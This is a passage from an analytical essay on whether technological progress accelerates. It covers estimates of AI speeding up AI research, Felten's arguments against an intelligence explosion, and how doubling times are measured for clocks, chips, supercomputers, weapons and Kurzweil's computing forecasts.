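Tadepalli also argues that AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, because efficiency alone isn't enough. The simple research equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could match a leading AI researcher, which he finds implausible. If AI can't take on more tasks, those that only people can do will limit progress, however efficiently AI does the rest. But new abilities without greater efficiency would only spread a fixed stock of computers over more tasks. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's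 simulations, and in most of them efficiency was the tighter constraint. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

#### How much faster researchers would have to work

METR reported that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) then estimated how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves.

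Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from training compute, the computing power used to train a model. The two multiply, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all of the additional growth. Suppose they used to supply half of the total growth rate. To double that total, their contribution must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total. If they used to supply two-thirds, their contribution must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra puts the required increase at 2.5- to 3-fold, which she widens to 2- to 3-fold because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain.

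Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour.

This would be enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour must keep growing faster than before just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that AI may now be speeding up research labour about tenfold. She compares this to a researcher who gets ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than nine extra colleagues.

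The tenfold figure is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report informally, though such reports are weak evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue that an earlier self-reported fourfold gain was very likely an overestimate.

Cotra's result also depends on how much labour matters relative to compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, which lowers the initial requirement from 4–9 times to 3.5–7.4 times. Tadepalli's main objection is that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute. In Cotra's formula, doubling experimental compute beyond its earlier trend would halve the labour required.

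#### Three stages of the feedback loop

Progress could double in speed once and then stop accelerating, with the doubling time staying at its new value or lengthening again. In the model from Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, software progress first speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, when AI takes over the research. The returns to research then determine whether progress accelerates or slows down.

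Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each:

1. **More capable AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate improvement in AI led to a large increase in labour.
2. **More labour increases total research effort.** A doubling in speed rules out the view that compute would prevent almost any gain from additional labour. Davidson still thinks that compute could become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the more plausible version.
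3. **More research effort makes AI more capable.** This also looks a little stronger, since some of the recent progress came from improvements that were easier to find than expected, such as those from reinforcement learning.

Davidson concludes that an accelerating feedback loop is more likely than he had thought, but that it "still could go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without such a loop.

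The second stage is the hardest to judge. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so plentiful labour wouldn't help much. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the issue as a question of how easily labour can replace compute in research. Extra AI labour keeps helping if the replacement is easy, but progress soon reaches a limit if each idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test. Tadepalli notes that published estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

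Compute could also hold back the third stage, because some algorithms may help only in very large training runs. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't increase capability until training compute catches up.

Progress could also stall if AI can't improve every step. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows when it is limited by the parts AI can't improve.

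They also estimate the strength of the whole loop, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points and that the returns to research are about one. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. The fourfold gain that Anthropic staff had reported, spread over the 16 points that AI had gained since early 2025, comes to only 9% per point.

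Cunningham and colleagues published that estimate in September 2026, before METR's report. If labour counts for half of research effort, Cotra's tenfold gain in labour would raise total effort only 3.2-fold (the square root of ten), or about 7.5% per point over the same 16 points. Both figures are averages over a period that began when AI was barely useful for research, so the most recent points may well have added more than the average. Cunningham and colleagues also think the feedback has been getting stronger.

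### Felten's case against faster growth

Felten's 2018 posts for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, give two arguments against this kind of acceleration. The first starts from the claim, which Christiano disputed, that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially. Felten adds that he knows of no theoretical reason to expect machine intelligence to reach infinity. By the second post, he considers faster-than-exponential growth "ruled out" and asks only whether exponential growth would be explosive.

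But his first post hadn't ruled it out. Being rare doesn't make something impossible, and an argument against infinite values doesn't apply to a rate that rises linearly or exponentially. Felten had written that ordinary superexponential growth doesn't produce a singularity. The research equation also provides the theoretical basis he was looking for, but only if the returns to research are high enough. In his reply about population growth, Christiano referred to economic models with this kind of feedback.

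Felten's second argument is better. He aimed it at the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Felten supposes that designing machines is like his chess example, where ratings rose only linearly, and that intelligence I improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = log I.

Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line, and its doubling time keeps getting longer. Felten says we can't know whether machine design works like this, but he finds it very plausible. His example is enough to refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that machines could take over all AI research without progress accelerating.

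However, Felten's equation assumes that a designer of a given skill always adds the same absolute amount to a machine's intelligence. Chip designers have instead made percentage improvements. If the designer's skill determines the percentage improvement, the equation becomes dI/dt = I log I, whose solution is a double exponential. The growth rate, log I, rises with intelligence, so the doubling time shrinks.

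The truth is probably in between, because percentage improvements also get harder to find. Multiplying the growth rate by I^(−β), as in the research equation, gives I^(−β) log I, which for any positive β rises at first but eventually falls. With logarithmic feedback, then, Felten would be right in the long run. To avoid that outcome, research capacity must rise with a power of the technology level, not just its logarithm.

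Chess is a favourable example for Felten. Its estimated returns are 0.83, which is below the threshold for acceleration, though the range of 0.53 to 1.12 extends above it. This is also the lowest central estimate in Tadepalli's list, where the figures for computer vision and language models are all above one.

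## How doubling times are measured, and what different technologies show

Two people who measure the same technology can get doubling times that differ by a factor of two or more, usually because they chose different measures of performance or different years.

### From raw data to a doubling time

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance, such as calculations per second per dollar.
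2. Keep only the record-setting points, meaning those that beat everything before them.
3. Take base-2 logarithms, so that each doubling adds 1.
4. Choose a time window.
5. Fit a straight line. Its slope is the growth rate in doublings per year.
6. Take the reciprocal to get the doubling time, and work out how uncertain it is.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, define a technology's long-run improvement using only the records set across its whole field, because single products and companies often level off while their field keeps improving.

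Mechanical clocks are a good small example. In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) collected figures on their errors. The table leaves out his medieval clocks, which have no definite dates.

| Year | Clock | Error (seconds per day) | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1580 | Tycho Brahe's | 30 | Yes |
| 1715 | Deadbeat escapement | 0.4 | Yes |
| 1758 | Bradley's | 0.102 | Yes |
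| 1759 | Harrison's, for use at sea | 0.143 | No |
| 1763 | Le Roy's, for use at sea | 0.158 | No |
| 1850 | Greenwich Observatory | 0.149 | No |
| 1877 | Berlin Observatory | 0.025 | Yes |
| 1900 | Leiden Observatory | 0.028 | No |
| 1904 | US Naval Observatory | 0.015 | Yes |

Lienhard measures accuracy as the number of days a clock runs before it is wrong by one second, or 1 divided by its daily error in seconds. A straight line through the logarithms of the five records gives a doubling time of 31 years, while keeping all nine clocks would give 35 years. The filter also excludes Harrison's clock, which, on a moving ship, kept time almost as well as Bradley's. That was arguably the greater achievement, but the measure doesn't account for where a clock has to work.

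With only five points, the 95% interval runs from 21 to 55 years. It is lopsided because doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, and the uncertainty is symmetrical only for the growth rate. The interval is probably too narrow, because the standard formula assumes that each point's error is independent, but inventors build on the previous record. Singh and colleagues describe the path of a typical technology as a random walk around an exponential, in which one lucky decade raises every later point.

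The choice of window matters more than any of this. The next table simply compares the first and last record in each period.

| Window | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1580–1904 | 11.0 | 30 years |
| 1580–1758 | 8.2 | 22 years |
| 1758–1904 | 2.8 | 53 years |
| 1758–1877 | 2.0 | 59 years |
| 1877–1904 | 0.7 | 37 years |

Whether these five clocks show progress slowing down or speeding up depends on the period chosen. Progress was less than half as fast after 1758 as before, but it sped up within the later period, when the doubling time fell from 59 years to 37.

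Records can also hide an ongoing slowdown. In 1850, an analyst who measured only up to the latest record would have reported a doubling time of 22 years, although no clock in the table had beaten Bradley's for 92 years.

### What changes with the units

Suppose one person measures x and another measures y = x^k, where k is a fixed positive number. Then log₂ y = k log₂ x, so y doubles k times each time x doubles, and the doubling time of y is that of x divided by k.

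Halving the width of a chip component allows four times as many components to fit in the same area. If the width halves every four years, the number of components doubles every two years. An engineer who tracks miniaturisation will therefore correctly report a doubling time twice as long as that reported by an engineer who tracks component counts.

But they will agree about acceleration. If the four-year doubling time shrinks to two years, the two-year doubling time shrinks to one, so both halve. The type of curve also stays the same. A growth rate that rises linearly still rises linearly when multiplied by k, and a hyperbola still reaches infinity on the same date.

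It therefore makes sense to say that one technology's doubling time has halved while another's has lengthened, but little sense to say that chips improve faster than clocks because their doubling time is shorter.

Taking a logarithm of the measure, by contrast, changes the type of curve, turning exponential growth into linear growth, as with chess ratings. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has this kind of scale. In *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. This steady rise doesn't mean the underlying progress is linear. At Cunningham and colleagues' 4.5 points per doubling in the efficiency of algorithms, 14 points are worth about three doublings a year.

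Adding or subtracting a constant can even turn acceleration into a slowdown. Lienhard's data on low temperatures show how. Temperature can't fall below absolute zero, so he used its reciprocal, 1/T, which can rise without limit. He then subtracted the value at room temperature, so that the scale started at zero. This is a sensible choice, but it changes the result:

| Measure of coldness | Doubling time, 1860–1877 | Doubling time, 1908–1933 |
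|---|---|---|
| 1/T | 11.3 years | 6.4 years |
| 1/T minus its value at room temperature | 5.2 years | 6.4 years |

Progress in refrigeration accelerated when measured by 1/T, the reciprocal of temperature, but slowed a little when measured by Lienhard's version, which subtracts the room-temperature value. The subtraction barely changes the later figures, because 1/T was by then far above its room-temperature value. Trends can be safely compared across technologies only when each measure has a natural zero.

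### Computing has both shrinking and growing doubling times

Gray's Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), divides the history of computing into three eras. His measure of performance is a machine's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, divided by the price of the system for three years. It doubled every seven years before transistors (1890–1960), every 2.3 years with discrete electronics (1955–1985) and every year after 1985, when manufacturers could put very many components on one chip. The growth rate therefore rose from 0.14 doublings a year to 0.43 and then to 1.

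That is a large acceleration, and Kurzweil also found that growth accelerated. But Kurzweil gave a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950, less than half of Gray's figure for the era that contains those years. Gray also drew a separate straight line for each era, and these lines can't show whether growth also accelerated within an era. Testing that requires a statistical comparison of the curves.

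The doubling time also depends on whether software is counted. Gray attributed the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware that improved 60% a year and software that improved 40%, which together multiply performance by about 2.2 each year. With hardware improvements alone, performance would have doubled about every 18 months.

Growth in other measures of computing slowed down. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He correctly predicted that it would rise from about 64 to about 65,000 by 1975. That year he revised the doubling time to two years. The 18-month figure came from his colleague David House, who was describing the speed of chips and so included the effect of faster clocks.

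Memory chips slowed more. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, cites a textbook account in which DRAM chip capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Hard drive prices fell steadily for about 30 years, then rose after floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011. Computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when Rieber's article appeared, which supports Kurzweil's preference for that measure but not his broader claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially.

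#### The Top500 supercomputers

The Top500 ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations. Slides from TOP500 (2018) put the combined speed of all 500 machines on the first list, in 1993, at 1.17 trillion operations per second. The total had reached 223 quadrillion by June 2013 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2013) and 18.74 quintillion by June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026).

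By these totals, the combined speed doubled every 1.1 years until 2013 and has doubled every 2.0 years since. The average doubling time over the whole 33 years is 1.4 years, which matches neither period.

A short window would be even worse. The total rose 25% between the November 2025 and June 2026 lists, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. But a single new Chinese machine, LineShine, supplied nearly 60% of the increase. Without it, the doubling time would be about three and a half years.

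*TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) gives a plausible explanation for the slowdown. The total used to grow faster than Moore's law because each new machine had better chips and more of them. But more chips need more electricity, and a building can supply only so much. Owners also began to keep their machines longer, so the average system's time on the list tripled between 2008 and 2017. In an article by The Next Platform (2019), TOP500 co-author Erich Strohmaier attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could pack more of them into a chip without overheating it.

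Part of the slowdown, however, may come from machines that never enter the list, since owners submit their systems voluntarily. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) note in *Green HPC* that most of the large cloud companies' systems have been missing for about ten years. They also find a clear break in the second half of 2013, so the gaps in coverage began at around the same time as the slowdown. The problem is probably getting worse. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. So although the list is good evidence that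 conventional supercomputers slowed down, it is poor evidence about the world's computing power.

The doubling times of these four measures can't be ranked, but their trends can be compared:

| Measure | Successive doubling times (years) | Latest growth rate divided by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar (Gray) | 7, 2.3, 1 | 7 |
| Components per chip (Moore) | 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 1.5, 2, 4 | 0.4 |
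| Combined speed of the Top500 | 1.1, 2.0 | 0.6 |

The last column would be the same if Moore had measured the width of components instead of counting them. Only the first measure accelerated, and it is the only one that begins before electronic computers. Most of its acceleration came with the move from mechanical machines and vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated chips. The other three measures all slowed down during the age of the integrated chip.

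### AI chips since 2023

Gray's measure has a fairly close modern counterpart. Epoch AI multiplies the operations per second of the AI chips sold each quarter by the number of bits in each operation, then divides by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the 12 quarterly values from 2023 to 2025 gives growth of 49% a year, so performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years (90% interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year and the doubling time is about 1.9 years.

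The steady line covers two very different periods. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, a rate at which it would double in about 12 years. It then roughly doubled each year while buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The doubling time fell about twelvefold because one generation of chips was replacing another, so growth could slow again when the switch is complete, until the next generation arrives.

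This series averages over everything customers bought instead of tracking records. Near the end of 2025, the best chip in the data, one of Google's, offered about two and a half times the average performance per dollar. Part of that gap comes from pricing, because Google makes the chip for its own use and Epoch AI counts only what it costs to procure. Epoch AI also compares two leading Nvidia chips. The GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which again implies a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Two chips are weak evidence, but they give no sign that the growth rate has risen since 2016.

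Kurzweil's curve implied a doubling time of about 0.93 years by 2023, well below Epoch AI's interval. Gray's doubling time in 1999 was one year. Neither comparison is exact, because Gray priced whole computers and included software, while Nvidia's high margins hold down performance per dollar. Still, anyone who thinks the long acceleration in computing has continued needs to explain why AI chips improve more slowly per dollar than Gray's computers did in the 1990s, even though companies now spend enormous sums on them.

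Number formats also affect the results. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch AI's data too, but it counts only 32-bit operations, so it misses many recent gains from chips that do less precise calculations much faster.

### Beyond computing

Lienhard compared 14 technologies to find out how the pace of improvement had changed since the Middle Ages. He left out measures of size for its own sake, such as the length of ships and the height of buildings, because he doubted that engineers were strongly motivated to increase them. He reported "time constants", each the time a measure takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72). Multiplying them by 0.69 gives doubling times.

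Technologies that began before the 1830s doubled roughly every 28 years. After that, each new technology tended to improve faster than earlier ones. The light an electric lamp produced per watt doubled every 11 years, the speed of aircraft every 9 years, the energy of particle accelerators every 1.8 years and the performance of computers about every nine months. On Lienhard's fitted curve, the doubling time of new technologies has halved every 25 years since 1832.

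Yet he found that an established technology keeps its original rate of improvement. The speed of land vehicles doubled every 34 years from the first steam railways to the jet-powered cars of the 1960s, even long after aircraft had overtaken them. If this is correct, technology as a whole can accelerate even though no single technology does. A measure that spans several technologies, such as computing power per dollar, would then follow a piecewise exponential, with its growth rate rising whenever a faster-improving technology takes over. Gray's three eras fit this pattern.

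Lienhard's evidence for constant rates is weaker than he suggests. He ended the steam engine's line at about 1850, when its efficiency began to approach a physical limit, and treated the technology as "complete". Cutting off data this way excludes some slowdowns from the fit. The clocks in his data also improved less than half as fast after 1758 as before, a change he noticed but described as a return to the long-run line.

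The break in the 1830s is also problematic because only four of the 14 technologies began before it. Lienhard also ranks doubling times that come from different units, but this can't explain the whole trend, because turning a 31-year doubling time into a nine-month one would require raising the measure to about the fortieth power.

Selection bias is a more serious worry, because Lienhard took his modern examples from a book of world records and from articles about fast-moving fields, where slow inventions were unlikely to appear.

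Singh and colleagues avoid that problem by covering nearly every technology. They sorted about five million US patents, granted between 1976 and 2015, into 1,757 technologies. Only 30 of these had good measurements of performance over time. Among the 30, the technologies that improved fastest were those whose patents were most central in the citation network, meaning that they lay on many of the paths linking earlier inventions to later ones. The researchers used this relationship to estimate how fast the other technologies improve.

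The estimates run from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. These rates compound continuously, so they imply doubling times of 36 years and less than four months. The mean is 19.2%, or a doubling every 3.6 years, and 82.7% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201 improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for integrated chips. Familiar examples of exponential technology are therefore far from typical. Candles improve by 2.8% a year, and batteries and fuel cells by 13.3%.

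The highest figures are also the least certain. All 20 of the fastest technologies involve software, and Singh and colleagues note that people have rarely measured software performance over long periods. The rates given for these technologies depend on a pattern found mostly in hardware.

The study can't show whether progress accelerates, because it assigns each technology one constant rate for the whole period. Singh and colleagues justify this by citing earlier studies, which found that performance follows exponential trends over the long run. Those findings match Lienhard's view of single technologies. They don't contradict his claim about new technologies, because the patents mix recent inventions with very old ones.

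### Counting milestones

Some arguments for acceleration use the time between major events rather than measures of performance. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted the major events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the computer. His graph has logarithmic scales, with how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. The points fall close to a straight line, with gaps of hundreds of millions of years at one end and a few years or decades at the other. Critics objected that he had picked the events himself, so he used fifteen lists by other people, including one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar".

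Several critics, including the physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled most of these lists for his own study, argue that such lists contain too many recent events because we know and care more about the recent past. The telephone and the internet appear as separate milestones, while tens of thousands of years of prehistory may contribute only one.

This bias could produce Kurzweil's line by itself. Suppose a historian chooses one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000. The gaps between them are 90, 900 and 9,000 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even if history never accelerated. A historian choosing events the same way in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward 1500. Averaging the fifteen lists removes errors that differ between them, but not this bias, which they share because they were all written at about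 the same time.

The best reply is that some of the long gaps don't depend on anyone's memory. Stone tools survive well, and archaeologists have dug up huge numbers of them. Early humans made hand axes for more than a million years with only modest changes in design. If toolmaking had changed as quickly then as it did in the last thousand years, archaeologists would have found plenty of evidence. This shows that technology changes much faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but not that it accelerated smoothly. Modis himself fitted an S-curve to the milestones and concluded that change was near its fastest and would begin to slow.

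We could learn little about doubling times from even a perfect list of milestones, because a milestone has no definite size. Suppose a technology starts at 1 and doubles every year, and historians record a milestone whenever it gains another 1. It takes 1 year to reach 2, another 0.58 years to reach 3, 0.42 to reach 4 and 0.32 to reach 5, so the gaps shrink although the doubling time never changes. If historians recorded a milestone at every doubling instead, the gaps would stay at one year. Kurzweil's chart would be evidence of a shrinking doubling time only if each milestone multiplied the level of technology by about the same factor, and nobody can check whether the step from writing to printing was as large as the step from printing to the computer.

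## Whether the data can tell the growth curves apart

Nagy and colleagues tested whether information technology grows exponentially over the long run. They ruled out a constant growth rate for all six measures they studied, but couldn't determine which kind of accelerating growth had taken place.

### Six measures of information technology

Nagy and colleagues took their data from Koh and Magee (2006), who had recorded how well people could store, transmit and process information with the best technology of each period. Koh and Magee measured each ability by performance and by performance per dollar, which gives six series. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, the transmission data from single cables to optical ones, and the computation data from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. Nagy and colleagues kept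 only the record-setting points, so they didn't need complete data on ordinary machines.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of each measure, which assumes a constant growth rate and independent errors. Neither assumption held. Records close together in time tended to lie on the same side of the line, and ignoring this makes a trend look more certain than it is, as in the clock example. Nagy and colleagues therefore let the errors be correlated, with the correlation fading as the gap between two records grows. With a time constant of ten years, for example, the errors of records one year apart have a correlation of 0.90, and those of records thirty years apart have a correlation of 0.05.

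They also replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ).

Here α and β set the starting level and the pace, and the doubling time changes by 0.69λ years every year. Growth is therefore exponential if λ is zero and hyperbolic if λ is negative. If λ is positive, the doubling time lengthens. In the earlier example, where the doubling time shrank by three months a year, λ is −0.36.

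The estimate of λ was negative and statistically significant for all six measures. Every fitted curve therefore had a finite-time singularity, but the margins of error on the dates were far too wide for them to mean much. A small change in slope moves the date a lot. A doubling time of 1.2 years reaches zero in 40 years if it shrinks by 0.03 years each year, but in 60 years if it shrinks by 0.02.

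Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argued that people should still treat such dates as deadlines by which the trend must give way to some other kind of growth. That follows if the trend is hyperbolic, which their data couldn't establish.

#### Comparing the accelerating curves

The hyperbola was only one candidate. Nagy and colleagues also fitted a piecewise exponential with one break, whose date they estimated from the data, and Kurzweil's double exponential. A curve with more parameters can bend closer to any set of points, so they compared the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

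BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L.

In this formula, k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, or how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. With 50 data points, an extra parameter adds 3.9 to the score, so it is worth including only if it makes the data at least seven times as likely.

The piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, all except bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. But the differences were too small to rank the three curves, and Nagy and colleagues said the double exponential might still give the best forecasts.

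Whether the doubling time is still shrinking matters more than the ranking, and rejecting constant growth over a whole century doesn't settle it. Growth could have followed a piecewise exponential, on which the doubling time is constant after the break. The doubling time may therefore not have been shrinking at the end of the century, and the next doubling may take as long as the last.

#### How much depends on the early machines

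*Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023) gives a different account of computing's history, in which each technology follows an S-curve but a general ability such as computation tends to follow a "pure exponential" as one technology replaces another. A chain of S-curves can produce either a constant or a shrinking doubling time. If each technology improves performance a thousandfold and lasts 20 years, performance doubles about every two years throughout. If each still brings a thousandfold improvement but successive technologies last 20, 15 and 10 years, the doubling time falls from about two years to one.

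The historical figures look more like growth with a shrinking doubling time. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, estimated that the computing power of a $1,000 machine rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. By these estimates, the doubling time fell from four years to two.

The computing figures from before 1940 are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several datasets and found that one showed tenfold growth every 20 years before the 1940s, while another showed a decline. Much of the computation data in both datasets came from Moravec, as did most of Koh and Magee's, so agreement between these series is weaker evidence than it seems. The storage and bandwidth measures, which don't depend on data from early calculators, also accelerated.

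### Eight centuries of small arms

Kott and colleagues used a much longer record, covering more than 120 infantry weapons from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. Unlike Nagy and colleagues, they directly compared a linearly rising growth rate with an exponentially rising one.

There is no agreed measure of how good an infantry weapon is. The energy of the projectile, for example, rose and fell over the centuries without any regular trend. Kott and colleagues therefore scored each weapon by multiplying together the projectile's speed, its mass, the weapon's effective range and its rate of fire, each raised to an exponent that determines how much it counts. For each of five growth curves, they chose the exponents that made the scores follow that curve as closely as possible.

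| Curve | BIC (lower is better) | Average forecast error | Exponent for rate of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-rate | −303 | 13.3% | 0.02 |
| Linearly rising rate | −326 | 11.2% | 0.39 |
| Cubic exponential | −315 | 17.9% | 0.92 |
| Exponentially rising rate | −318 | 11.4% | 0.37 |
| Piecewise exponential | −334 | 15.3% | 0.65 |

The forecast errors come from three tests in which Kott and colleagues predicted later weapons using only those known in 1800 or 1900.

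They rejected constant-rate growth partly because its exponent for rate of fire was almost zero. That would mean rate of fire hardly mattered, although weapon designers worked for centuries to increase it. Of the remaining curves, they preferred the one with a linearly rising rate as the best overall on simplicity, BIC, closeness of fit and forecast error. On this curve, the score's doubling time falls from about 180 years in 1300 to 45 in 1600 and 23 in 2000.

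The piecewise exponential had the best BIC and the closest fit, but it forecast worse than even the constant-rate curve. However, two of the three forecasting tests used data only up to 1800, and the break was in 1832, so a forecaster had no way to estimate the growth rate after the break.

The BIC comparison also favored that break unfairly because Kott and colleagues chose its date rather than estimating it, so the date didn't count as a parameter. They chose 1832 because of Lienhard's work and because gunmakers introduced several major inventions around that time, including the percussion cap. Counting the date would usually add about 4.8 points to the piecewise curve's BIC, reducing its lead over the linearly rising rate from 8 points to about 3.

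A more serious problem is that the measure of performance changes with the curve. A longbow shoots about 5 arrows a minute and the M27 assault rifle can fire 700 rounds, a 140-fold increase. With the exponents in the table, this increase multiplies the score by 1.1 under constant-rate growth, by 7 under the linearly rising rate and by 94 under the cubic exponential. BIC is meant to compare curves fitted to the same data, but here each curve has its own set of scores. The 8-point BIC gap between the linearly and exponentially rising rates is therefore weak evidence, especially as their forecast errors are almost identical.

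A fairer test would set the exponents, perhaps from firing trials, before fitting any curve. Without that, the study gives some support for acceleration over eight centuries but little reason to choose a linear rise over an exponential one.

### Kurzweil's formula after 2005

A formula published years ago can face a harder test, because its author couldn't adjust it to fit later data. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil fitted this one to twentieth-century computers:

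log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The growth rate rises exponentially, with the following results:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ (10 million billion) | 0.9 years |

Kurzweil considered 10¹⁶ enough to match a human brain, and predicted that $1,000 would buy it "around the year 2023". According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book's main text gives only about 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s. The formula reaches that level around the end of 2025, and for 2032 it gives more than a hundred times as much as the main text.

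#### The shortfall in 2023

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists several chips on sale in 2023, which offered between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, about 80 to 200 times less than the formula gives. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) reports a similar gap of two orders of magnitude, using the data in Kurzweil's own 2024 book.

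The size of the gap depends on what counts as a calculation. For Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, the list counts only general-purpose calculations. A commenter pointed out that the card's specialised circuits are much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Their highest advertised speed assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. On that basis, the card offered about 8 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for $1,000, which is 16 times its figure in the list but still only a thirteenth of what the formula predicts. Hardware in 2023 was three to seven years behind Kurzweil's curve, depending on the method of counting.

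Other commenters blamed the gap on Nvidia's high profit margins. Margins can't explain the whole gap, because AMD made very little profit that year and its graphics card in the same list was no closer to the formula.

#### Whether the growth rate kept rising

A curve can be right about acceleration and still give the wrong level, so the growth rate is a better test. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings over the 18 years to 2023, while the formula gives 17.8, or a 220,000-fold improvement.

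Kurzweil's formula gives a growth rate of 0.88 doublings per year for 2005. At that rate, computing power per dollar would have doubled 15.9 times by 2023. By his own figures, it actually grew by an average of 0.75 doublings per year, the rate the formula gives for 1991. In his 2024 book, as in his radio interview that year, he calls the long-term trend a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic chart.

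Other datasets show when the formula began to fail. The table compares average doubling times over several periods.

| Period | Source of data | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2014 | Rieber's instructions per second per dollar | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 2000–2014 | Rieber's instructions per second per dollar | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 2005–2023 | Kurzweil's 2024 book | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |
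| 2011–2017 | AI Impacts, cheapest 32-bit calculations | 1.0 years | 3.0–4.8 years |

The formula matches the long-run average almost exactly but then predicts shorter doubling times than those observed. The last row exaggerates the slowdown because it leaves out gains from less precise arithmetic. Even so, none of the later figures is below 1.2 years, the doubling time the formula had already reached in 2000. The average for AI chips sold since 2023 is also longer, at 1.7 years.

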